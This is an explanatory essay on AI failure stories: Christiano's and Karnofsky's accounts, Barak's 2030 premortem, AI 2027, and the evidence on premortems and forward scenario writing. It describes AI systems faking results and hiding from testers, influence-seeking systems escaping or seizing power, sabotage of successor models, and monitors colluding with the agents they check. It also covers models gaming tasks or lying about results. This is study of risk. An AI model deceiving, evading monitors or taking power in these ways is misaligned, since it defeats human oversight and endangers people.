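# Failure stories about advanced AI: why they are written, how they differ from optimistic visions, and whether they improve decisions

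## What a failure story about advanced AI is

A failure story is a concrete account of how the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ends badly. It has actors, such as a company or a government, and a series of steps, each with a cause, that lead from a recognisable world to a disaster. Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies write such accounts, and many present them as planning tools. Other writers describe a good future worth aiming for, as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, did in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). Neither kind of writing obviously improves decisions. The question is harder to discuss because people use "story", "scenario" and "forecast" interchangeably.

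### Misalignment and concentration of power

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Their example is an AI that gives confident answers that pass human checking, although it knows they are wrong. They distinguish misalignment from mistakes, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and from misuse, where a human user gives the harmful instruction. They acknowledge that they use "knows" very broadly, to include even a bias that training has instilled like an instinct.

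Such aims could arise from the way developers train AI. They let a system attempt tasks and reinforce whatever scores well, often as judged by human raters. Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, points out that the raters will sometimes be wrong, and that training then rewards answers that merely look good. Over many rounds the system may learn to deceive. Testers cannot settle whether it has, because good behaviour and a good imitation of it look the same to them. Karnofsky compares the problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who hid his doping so well that for years he seemed unusually clean. He admits that the argument is far from watertight, and that this kind of training might work.

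Concentration of power means that a few people, a company or a government gain lasting control over others through AI, which may do exactly what its owners ask. Karnofsky imagines an authoritarian government that builds very capable AI in a state project, or steals a model from a developer elsewhere. He thinks that a lead of a few months could give it technology hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's. The government could then watch and defeat its enemies worldwide, prolong its ruler's life indefinitely and perhaps make its control permanent. If the government builds its own system for this purpose, the case is neither misuse nor misalignment as Shah and colleagues define them, because both definitions require the harm to go against the developer's intent, and here the developer intends it.

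Loss of control overlaps with misalignment but is not the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts this definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

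### One danger in five forms

Suppose an AI company loses control of a system it uses for research. Here is that danger in five forms. Every detail is invented, including the probability.

- As a forecast: There is a 5% chance that, before the end of 2030, a leading AI company will announce that it has lost control of a system it uses for research and cannot regain it.
- As a threat model: An AI system that does a company's research has access to the company's code and computers. If it has aims its developers did not intend, it could copy itself to machines nobody monitors or tamper with the training of its successor.
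- As a scenario with no claim to likelihood: Suppose that in 2029 a company finds copies of its research system on servers it does not own. Its share price halves, the government occupies its data centres, and its rivals must decide whether to switch off their own systems.
- As fiction written to entertain: Mara reached the lab at three in the morning and found every screen lit. The machine greeted her by name, then asked after her brother, who had been dead for a year.
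- As a failure story: A company that is two months behind a rival lets its research system test its own successor, because the human testers are slow. The system fakes some results, an engineer notices, and her manager retrains the system until the odd numbers stop. By autumn the successor runs the company's servers, and nobody on the staff can shut it down without its help.

If a forecast says that an event will happen by 2030, anyone can check it after that year, and a forecaster who makes many such claims builds up a record. A threat model describes a route to harm, and it needs no plot or characters. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model of how people come to build powerful AI and a risk model of how that AI leads to catastrophe. Companies also use threat models in practice. Shah and colleagues want realistic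 descriptions of the most likely ways to misuse AI, including the expected damage, so that developers know which capabilities to test for.

The 2029 scenario describes what would follow if something happened, without predicting that it will. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is a real example, an economic memo written as if from June 2028. CitriniResearch described it as "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to explore a possibility that others had neglected. In the memo, AI has displaced white-collar workers en masse, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% and US unemployment has reached 10.2% (Fortune, 2026). A label at the top of a scenario does not determine how people read it, though, and Wall Street did not take this one very seriously. The trading firm Citadel Securities responded with economic data, much as one would respond to a forecast. A Bloomberg article,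 *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), suggested that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

People who write failure stories usually mean them as more than suppositions but less than predictions. Someone who writes the fifth version doesn't believe in that particular manager, but does believe that a company in a race will tend to train away the visible signs of a problem, and that this can leave the problem in place. A reader who thinks that companies would stop and investigate has a real objection, but whether the handover comes in winter doesn't affect the claim.

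### Two early examples

The researcher Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like*, an influential early failure story, to the LessWrong forum on 17 March 2019. It describes a gradual version of failure and a sudden one. Christiano (2019) thought that failure would probably not match the stereotype at the time, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity.

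The gradual failure, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error works well for persuading someone but badly for helping them find out what is true, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes the pursuit of measurable goals far more powerful, and improving the measures then stops giving people what they wanted. In this story, police forces drive down complaints by hiding their failures and suppressing reports. On paper, investors own ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence. People may really get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees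 that things have gone wrong.

Christiano's sudden failure begins in training. Developers search through a huge number of possible behaviors for a system and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Selecting for systems that seem well-behaved makes the problem worse if it teaches influence-seekers to seem well-behaved. At first the influence-seekers do useful work and look harmless. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures in automated systems, when society depends on those systems too much to recover. The influence-seekers now gain more by securing power after the catastrophe than by cooperating. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he also described a quiet variant in which military leaders give an order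 and find that it is not carried out. He did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, and he expected something closer to the stereotype if AI progress were fast enough.

The post includes no company names or dates, which puts it close to a threat model. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", and he based his concern on the general pattern. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he told his audience that one could cut almost any single thing he said and still be left with some risk. Relying on no single detail makes the argument sturdier, but it also makes it harder for a critic to find a detail that would count against the argument if it were wrong.

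Karnofsky's story, published in January 2023, has much more plot. He described it as "more about visualizing possibilities than about providing arguments", and he set it in a world much like that of its time, a method he calls nearcasting. Companies begin by using AI for jobs such as customer service. When the systems say false or offensive things, the companies train them to stop, and the fix appears to work. Later the companies give the systems open-ended tasks, such as finding a profitable trading strategy, and some systems fake research data or steal money through security holes. After more training, incidents become rare, but the systems have learned to avoid getting caught.

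In the middle of the story, two employees argue about a chart that shows incidents falling. One takes it as proof that the safety training works, while the other says that more patient and cunning systems would produce the same chart. The company continues, mostly because a less cautious competitor would do so anyway. Later, AI systems at a bank disable its security so that another AI can rob it, and a party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country. By the time many people call for a halt, AI systems run too much of the economy for a halt to work, and the systems end up with essentially all the power. Karnofsky thought it very unlikely that the details would match the future, but hoped the story would convey the dynamics that worried him. In *Success without dignity*, he calls it a "failure story" and presents it alongside two "success stories".

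Christiano's and Karnofsky's stories both show that good behaviour in tests can mislead. Karnofsky's is more detailed, and its two employees also show the reader how a reasonable person with a deadline, looking at real data, could be misled.

### Why so few people wrote them

When asked why concrete accounts of AI catastrophe were so rare, Christiano guessed at several reasons. Such stories are hard and slow to write. Any detailed story written in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to some reader with the right background, which is demoralising, especially if others use the error to discredit the writer's wider view. It is also unclear what anyone should do with the finished story. And many of the people most interested in the future of AI expected a very rapid takeoff, which leaves less of a story to tell.

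In its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), AI Impacts, a small research group that tries to forecast the future of AI, proposed that writers draft a story, ask for comments on its realism, and revise it until the objections subside. This helps correct errors but adds work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, says the scenario took five people working full-time for more than half a year. His team also held a contest for other people's scenarios, which drew about 15 entries, most of which he considered poor. He thinks many people at AI companies could do better but are too busy building the technology, and that keeping quiet also spares them criticism when they turn out to be wrong.

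### The charge of science fiction

People in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Writing about it as a story invites the comparison. In her interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about the charge that AI 2027 is "just sci-fi". He replied that most fiction writers aim to entertain or prove a point, whereas he and his colleagues tried to guess what would actually happen and supported their guesses with research. He considers most fiction dangerous to learn from because its writers are not even trying to represent reality correctly. He had seen the difference at an AI Impacts workshop, where some participants wrote dated timelines starting from the present and others wrote about a character's day in 2035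 with her AI husband.

Readers cannot see whether an author intends a story as a forecast, however, and good prose makes it harder to tell. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging, although Kokotajlo says that the content remained the team's best guess. The scenario's dated predictions are stronger evidence that it is a forecast, because critics can check them. Kokotajlo expects plenty of criticism in 2027 for the parts his team got wrong. But he considers that exact course of events extremely unlikely, so one wrong date would prove little about the scenario as a whole.

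Some writing belongs on neither side. *Science fiction for hire?* introduces the term "creative futurism" for work that uses a novelist's skills under constraints of purpose and context. One example is the set of near-future drone scenarios that the science fiction author Joanne Anderton wrote for the organisation Trusted Autonomous Systems. The AI Impacts catalogue *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* separates mainstream entertainment from stories that authors revise for realism, but includes both if they contain enough that is plausible or evocative in the right way.

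### What authors hope to gain

Authors and advocates claim four main benefits for failure stories:

- Writing one can expose gaps in an abstract view, which is why AI Impacts wants to check whether hypothesised routes to extinction have any plausible concrete form.
- It can test a plan, since AI Impacts asks the same of proposed routes to safety.
- It can name warning signs in advance, as Karnofsky does with the colluding bank systems, while showing how people might explain them away.
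- It can persuade: Kokotajlo hopes that the more people think about where AI is heading, the more of them will see the dangers and steer away.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky said that much of the case for planning ahead, including through stories, depends on the theory that AI could advance much faster than anyone expects. If it advances slowly, people have more chance to learn from events as they happen. The aim of persuading readers can also conflict with a story's other aims. Kokotajlo says his team wrote AI 2027 with no particular lesson in mind, but an author who wants readers to avoid a danger has a reason to make it vivid, whether or not that makes the story more accurate.

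## Assuming the failure and asking how it happened

Christiano and Karnofsky both start from a recognisable present and follow events forward to a disaster. A writer can also start from the disaster by choosing a bad outcome and a rough date, assuming the outcome has happened, and listing what could have caused it. People can then discuss causes without first arguing about whether the failure will happen.

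For the same reason, the method cannot show how likely the failure is. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% and decides, after working backwards, that half of all such disasters would come from misuse. Her estimate for a disaster caused by misuse is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Working backwards gave her only the 50%, and if she forgets the 10%, she will be far too worried. Kokotajlo objects to stories written backwards, but project teams have worked backwards from imagined failures since at least 2007.

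### Barak's five families

Boaz Barak applied the method to AI as a whole in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an informal essay of July 2026. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, but he wrote on behalf of neither. He opens with the promises of "Machines of Loving Grace", among them an end to most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. Then he asks the reader to imagine that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. He says the year could just as well be 2035 or 2040. He calls himself an optimist and thinks things will more likely than not go well.

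He sorts the possible causes into five overlapping groups: catastrophic misuse, misalignment and loss of control, concentration of power, a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian countries, and a mixture he calls a "hot mess". He considers several groups partly because a remedy for one, such as restricting access to models, can make another worse.

Barak worries less than many people do about AI being misused for cyberattacks. He argues that software is insecure because developers earn money from new features while others often bear the cost of security holes, and because hospitals and city halls cannot afford staff to install every patch. Cheap AI labour would ease both problems, so he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, though attackers may adopt it sooner. He is less sure about biological weapons. Most weapons of mass destruction require materials and factories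 that are hard to obtain, but the main obstacle to making a biological weapon may be a lack of knowledge. Because freely available models keep improving, he thinks that having models refuse dangerous questions only delays the threat, and that governments should use the delay to screen orders for synthetic DNA and detect outbreaks earlier.

Barak's concern about concentration of power starts with domestic government, whereas Karnofsky imagined an authoritarian state racing ahead of everyone else. A government that wants to persecute its opponents needs officials, who can leak, blow the whistle or resign, but AI systems in the same jobs would do none of these things. Existing laws were not written with such systems in mind, and legislatures and courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. Barak takes less seriously the prospect that AI will make human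 labour worthless and split society into a permanent overclass and underclass, because he thinks that as long as democracy survives, voters in that much pain would force the government to act.

One possible safeguard is an AI with a good enough character to refuse to take part in a power grab. Barak thinks relying on this is "doomed to fail", because a model in a classified facility cannot go home, read the news or talk to a neighbour, and so may have no information about what its work is for. He also considers it undemocratic for a company to build an AI that decides for itself when to leak state secrets. He would rather give strong AI systems to the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government.

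The geopolitical failure stories are more conventional. Barak fears a world in which China is dominant and still authoritarian, and he points out that China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. He thinks export controls can gain some time, but that the United States and its allies mainly need to build more of their own power plants and data centres.

### How the "hot mess" unfolds

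If AI does turn out badly, Barak guesses that the outcome will be a hot mess, with no single event or cause to blame. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict. He says that such a failure is unpredictable by nature, but he sketches one way it could happen:

1. Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, fairly or not.
2. Public opinion sours, the construction of data centres slows, and computing power becomes scarce.
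3. Companies reserve their computing power for the most lucrative clients, which widens the gap between the "compute rich" and the "compute poor".
4. A terrorist group uses AI to carry out an attack, online or physical, that does serious but not catastrophic damage.
5. The US government panics and keeps all new models from general release. It also wants the scarce computing power for itself. The best models now work only on national security and on AI research inside the companies that built them.
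6. Rumours spread about how powerful these hidden models have become. Once or twice a misaligned model acts in the outside world without authority, and the public learns from the incident what such models can do.
7. China stops releasing its models openly and begins an intensive secret effort to build AGI and then superintelligence.
8. Each country fears the other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they raced to build the hydrogen bomb. One of them comes to believe that it has a large but temporary advantage, and the temptation to strike first is too strong.

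Nobody in this outline wants a catastrophe, and most of the decisions would look reasonable at the time. For example, many people would support a government that restricted AI models after terrorists had used one. Misaligned AI appears only in the sixth step, where it adds to the rumours, and removing that step would not save anyone. In Christiano's sudden failure, by contrast, an outside shock matters because AI systems are ready to exploit it.

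One of the weaker links is Barak's unexplained assumption that American restrictions would lead China to stop sharing its own models. China might instead keep sharing them, and win customers and allies by supplying the countries that American companies no longer serve. The assumption is at least easier to find in the outline than it would be in a general warning about an arms race.

Barak's guess that a failure would probably be a hot mess also commits him to less than it seems to. He defines the category as both "none of the above" and "all of the above", and historians find several causes for almost any disaster. Even a takeover by misaligned AI would probably involve hurried companies and a slow government. To test the guess, someone would first have to set a limit on how much of the blame a single cause can carry in a hot mess.

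### Bounded misalignment

Barak compares two well-known stories of AI takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI named Sable manipulates its own training, escapes, and releases a virus so that desperate humans will give it computing power and laboratories to find a cure. In AI 2027, each generation of AI helps build and align the next, until a badly misaligned system secretly makes its successor worse. Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and takes place in plausible institutions. But he considers it less likely than he once might have, given what researchers have learned from recent models.

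His reason is that when current models fail, the failure usually has something to do with the task they were given. A model may follow the letter of its instructions and miss their purpose, try to finish the task by breaking rules the user would obviously have wanted it to respect, or lie about the result. By and large, Barak says, models do not pretend to work on a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of their own. He calls this pattern "bounded misalignment".

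If he is right, developers can use AI systems to watch each other. One model does a task, and a second has the separate task of checking it. Either may fail, but they have no common goal for which to conspire, so adding more monitors helps. As a hypothetical example, if each monitor catches a given failure half the time and the monitors err independently, five of them will all miss it with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the monitors collude with the model they are checking, five are no better than one. Real monitors will often share blind spots, especially if they are copies of the same model, so the true benefit would be smaller than in the example. Barak adds that developers could use monitors stronger than the models they check. A developer who feared scheming might avoid this, since a stronger monitor would also be a more capable schemer.

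If misalignment is bounded, failure stories about AIs with goals of their own become less likely. These include the stories of Sable, the deceptive agents in AI 2027 and the influence-seekers in Christiano's sudden failure. Christiano's gradual failure is no less likely, because its systems pursue the measurable goals that people give them, which is bounded misalignment on the scale of a whole society. The hot mess is also no less likely, since it requires only occasional unauthorised behaviour.

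Barak thinks even bounded failures could do extreme damage as people give AI more important work, above all the work of building better AI. He replaces AI 2027's numbered generations with a continuous process, Agent(t), whose level of misalignment changes over time. He expects that level either to grow or to shrink, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. Small differences would compound. If each of ten generations had 10% less misalignment than the one before, about 35% of the original amount would remain, while 10% more each time would raise it to about 2.6 times the original. These percentages are only an illustration, and Barak notes that misalignment has more than one dimension. He is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, but he says this remains to be seen.

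The evidence for this is fairly thin. Barak says in a footnote that he has not precisely defined bounded misalignment or justified the claim that it is the main kind in current models, and that he does not guarantee it will last. His best argument is that models are already very capable and still do not seem to scheme. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, with a 125-page summary of its reasoning. A system that can carry out a plan that long could presumably carry out a long deception too.

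But a model that schemed well would also seem not to scheme, which is the problem Karnofsky's two employees had with their chart of falling incidents. Barak is aware of this objection and proposes that developers monitor models throughout training, so that they have a chance to catch scheming while the models are still bad at it. This would work if the ability to deceive develops gradually, but much less well if it appears suddenly between two checks.

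In an online discussion of the essay, Barak also named two developments that would change his mind. The first would be if researchers observed behaviour that makes sense only if models have lasting goals of their own, which stay the same whether a model is acting, monitoring or doing anything else. The second would be if companies replaced many separate agents that have limited information with one entity that knows everything and talks to everyone. He thinks deploying such an entity is a bad idea.

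These conditions give a way to judge whether real incidents count against Barak's argument. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers to get a better score on a test has done something dangerous and probably illegal, but it is still working on its task, so the incident need not count against him. A group of agents that help each other evade their controls because they are all working to finish the same job would be a bigger problem for his argument. They would be colluding even though they had no secret goal Z and their misalignment was still bounded. His argument for monitoring would then depend on whether the monitor keeps to its task of checking or comes to share the aim of the agents it is supposed to check.

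### The premortem

Working backward from an assumed failure is older than its use for AI. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein described a version for teams about to start a project. After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally not mention for fear of being impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

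Klein thought that projects often fail because people with doubts do not voice them during planning. Criticising a plan in an ordinary meeting may look disloyal, but in a premortem the leader declares that the project has failed, so a good explanation of the failure looks clever. In one of Klein's examples, a team was working on software for military planners. A member who had said nothing in a long opening meeting pointed out during the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a premortem revealed that a research team had no time to prepare its business case before a company review, a problem nobody had raised in a 90-minute meeting.

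The inventor of the method chose these success stories himself. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in American national security, are also enthusiastic. Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, and the two report that the team learned something new from a premortem in each of about two dozen reviews. They also warn that the results can leak to the press or Congress, and that participants can use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan, so they ran their government premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

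Barak's essay lacked that privacy because he published it for anyone to read. He also had no project team and no single plan to repair. He could still use the method to imagine a failure and how it happened, but not to get silent colleagues to speak. Some of the most useful reasons for a failure at an AI company may be ones that an employee would write on a slip of paper but would not publish under his own name.

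### What the "30%" counts

Klein cited one 1989 paper, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, to support the method. In his summary, imagining that an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes by 30%. People who recommend premortems often repeat the figure.

Jason Collins explains in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that Mitchell and her co-authors compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group produced about 30% more reasons for the event, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that would have listed ten possible causes of failure might list thirteen, and the extra three could all be wrong.

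Klein turned a count of reasons into a measure of accuracy by using the word "correctly". Later writers have gone further. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping clinic patients to stop smoking, credits premortems with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The 1989 result supports only the claim that people who assume a failure has happened think of more explanations, which is still useful to a team that has run out of ideas.

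### Lower confidence and better plans

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Each student evaluated the plan under one of five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins attributed the fall in confidence to assuming that failure was certain and focusing on reasons for it.

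A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to assess a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. The plan gave everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, group and individual premortems did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence.

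Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Planners often are, but neither experiment shows that these students were, or that their lower ratings were closer to the plan's real chances of success. Their confidence may have risen later because they had improved the lockdown plan, or only because proposing some solutions made them feel better.

The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes in detail. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six. Some teams learned to brainstorm and others to run a premortem, and each had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the answers for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method a team had used. The premortem teams found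 more risks that scored well on both. They were also more likely to identify serious problems that had occurred in the historical project the exercise was based on, and that the people running it had missed.

This comes closer to measuring accuracy than a count of reasons does, because someone could check the teams' answers against events. But it is a single case, and the 101 participants formed at most 25 teams. They were also experts on the kind of project they were judging, with decades of similar projects to draw on, and nobody has that experience with AGI.

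Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams on a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were about excessive complexity, yet few teams simplified their designs.

Linnea Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some then imagined doing badly and gave reasons, while others imagined doing well or considered the outcome without being told which way it went. Imagining failure reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad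 luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. It made no difference to whether they took action to improve their results.

Gandhi and her co-authors studied individuals, whereas in a meeting a colleague might challenge a convenient excuse. Still, the finding is a reason to look at who causes the disaster in a failure story and who wrote it. In Barak's hot mess, angry voters, terrorists, a panicking government and China take most of the decisive steps. AI companies contribute by favouring rich clients and failing to contain one or two models. Events may well unfold that way, and one essay by one OpenAI employee is not evidence of a general bias. An AI company running the same exercise could correct for possible bias by asking its staff to list only causes within the company's control.

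The number of reasons a leader asks for may matter too. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, either before an exam or just after they learned their grades. The effect on their judgements depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail might conclude that failure is unlikely, even after listing eleven good reasons for it.

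Hindsight creates the opposite risk. People tend to see an event as more predictable once they know that it happened. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth called this "creeping determinism", and suggested that trying to explain an outcome makes the facts that fit it stand out. Participants in a premortem know that the failure is imaginary, so the effect may be weaker for them. But someone who has spent an afternoon explaining how AI went wrong in 2030 could become more certain that it will go wrong, merely because the explanation was convincing. A fall in confidence after a premortem could reflect this bias or a sensible correction of earlier overconfidence, and we can't tell which from the students' ratings alone.

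## Writing the future forward, one step at a time

The forward method leaves the ending open, whereas a premortem starts from an assumed failure and looks for its causes. The writer describes the next year in as much detail as they can defend, takes that year as given, and then writes the following one. Critics challenge the steps they find implausible, and the writer revises them. The story should end in disaster only if the earlier steps lead there.

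### The workshop and "What 2026 looks like"

In June 2021 AI Impacts held a two-day online workshop on the method, which Kokotajlo organised with Katja Grace. Participants wrote short future histories, or vignettes, and then criticised each other's. The announcement gave examples of good questions, such as whether the US government would have stepped in by that point, and why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need literary talent or even realistic views, because the point was to write down the views they had and then improve them.

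The workshop was part of a larger project in which AI Impacts wanted to test abstract views against concrete cases, find themes that recur across many stories, and cover enough of the plausible futures to make people's thinking less biased. Whether a collection of stories can reduce bias depends on who writes it. AI Impacts had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of scenarios, and people who spend two days writing about the future of AI probably expect more from AI than most people do.

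The best-known vignette, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), came from one of the organisers. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and continued year by year to 2026. He said that repeatedly asking himself what would really happen next made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". Several times he kept a step he found implausible because he could not think of a better one.

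In his history, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but erratic. The hype is "insane" in 2023 and fades in 2024, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025 AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, as well as human experts. By 2026 AI assistants do profitable work, investors are very excited about AI start-ups and chips are scarce again, but the world economy grows no faster than before.

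In one passage, millions of people talk to chatbots, and many ask them about their feelings. Inconsistent answers embarrass the companies, so they train each chatbot to keep to one account of itself. Flatly denying any feelings bores users, so the chatbots learn to talk about pain, pleasure and an unjust system. Kokotajlo says in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that he would not have thought of any of this without asking how one year would affect the next.

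Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI reached human level at Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025, and the expected flood of AI propaganda did not come. Alexander had joined Kokotajlo's next project by then, so he was not a neutral judge. He also did not mention that the forecast had Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. Still, the forecast was a good one, because in 2021 it put chatbots at the centre of the next five years.

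The mistake about propaganda matters more than the wrong dates, because Kokotajlo built later events on it. In *What 2026 looks like*, AI-written propaganda already shapes American political debate in 2024. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and American politics is close to paralysis. Grace objected to an early step, the claim that most Americans got their news from social media. Kokotajlo added her objection to the text but kept the storyline. When a writer builds each year on the one before, early errors carry into later years, so a critic helps most by challenging the early years.

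### How the team made AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They explain in it that they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again.

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also wrote five research supplements, on timelines, the speed of later progress, computing power, the goals of AI systems, and security. Kokotajlo says the team worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, revising each in light of the other. They put the computing figures straight into the story but used the timelines model mostly to check that the dates were not absurd.

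More than 100 people commented on a draft in the largest round of feedback, at the end of 2024. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds about an important forecast, according to its *About Us* page. Comments helped less with politics. In an early draft, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law, and the authors removed this when the bill failed. They also asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 election, found that nobody knew, and chose Vice President Vance as their best guess.

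When the story reached 2027 and the trends became a poor guide, Kokotajlo's team paused to run tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies or AI systems and decide what to do as events unfold. In one game, somebody proposed using very capable AI to build a lie detector that works on humans. The players realized that two rival governments could test each other's leaders every day to verify a treaty, which made a treaty possible. A president could also test his own staff for loyalty, and in the game this led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said his team had not been thinking about lie detectors until then. They considered turning a whole game into the scenario but decided to write their own and borrow ideas from the games.

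The AI Futures Project has since run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan happens in some, and a world war happens in a few.

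These results are weak evidence about the real future. Every game starts two steps from superintelligence, so it's unsurprising that most reach it. But a tabletop exercise can produce ideas that a lone writer might miss, because the player who acts for China is trying to win, not to serve the plot.

### Does the method avoid a chosen ending?

Kokotajlo's main argument for the method is that "most stories are written backwards". An author decides how the story will end and arranges events to get there, but real events in 2026 don't happen because a plot requires them in 2027.

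*What 2026 looks like* stops before anything terrible happens, but Kokotajlo later disclosed that his unfinished chapter on 2027 ended in an AI takeover. When he wrote it, his median date for advanced AI was around 2029. He said that the story was built on trends, with events added as detail, and that those trends led to takeover. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story plausible without noticing where it was going.

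So Kokotajlo had not picked the ending first, but the trends he picked largely determined it. He could fairly reply that forecasts ought to work this way, and that if someone's beliefs imply a takeover in 2027, it's better that they find out. But a writer who expected AI progress to stall could follow the same rules just as honestly and reach an uneventful ending. The method keeps an author from adjusting the events of 2024 to reach a chosen outcome in 2027, but it doesn't correct for the beliefs that make one version of 2024 seem more plausible than another.

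A forward story also tends to leave out surprises. Suppose that each year has a 20% chance of a major shock, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips. A writer who always picks the most likely course will write five years without a shock, but the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Tabletop exercises help because the players introduce shocks of their own.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote AI 2027 without trying to reach any particular ending, and there is no reason to doubt this for the first ending they wrote, in which the AI race continues. They wrote the second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. By Kokotajlo's own standard, the second ending is partly written backwards from a chosen outcome, so readers should give it less weight as a forecast.

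### From automated coding to loss of control

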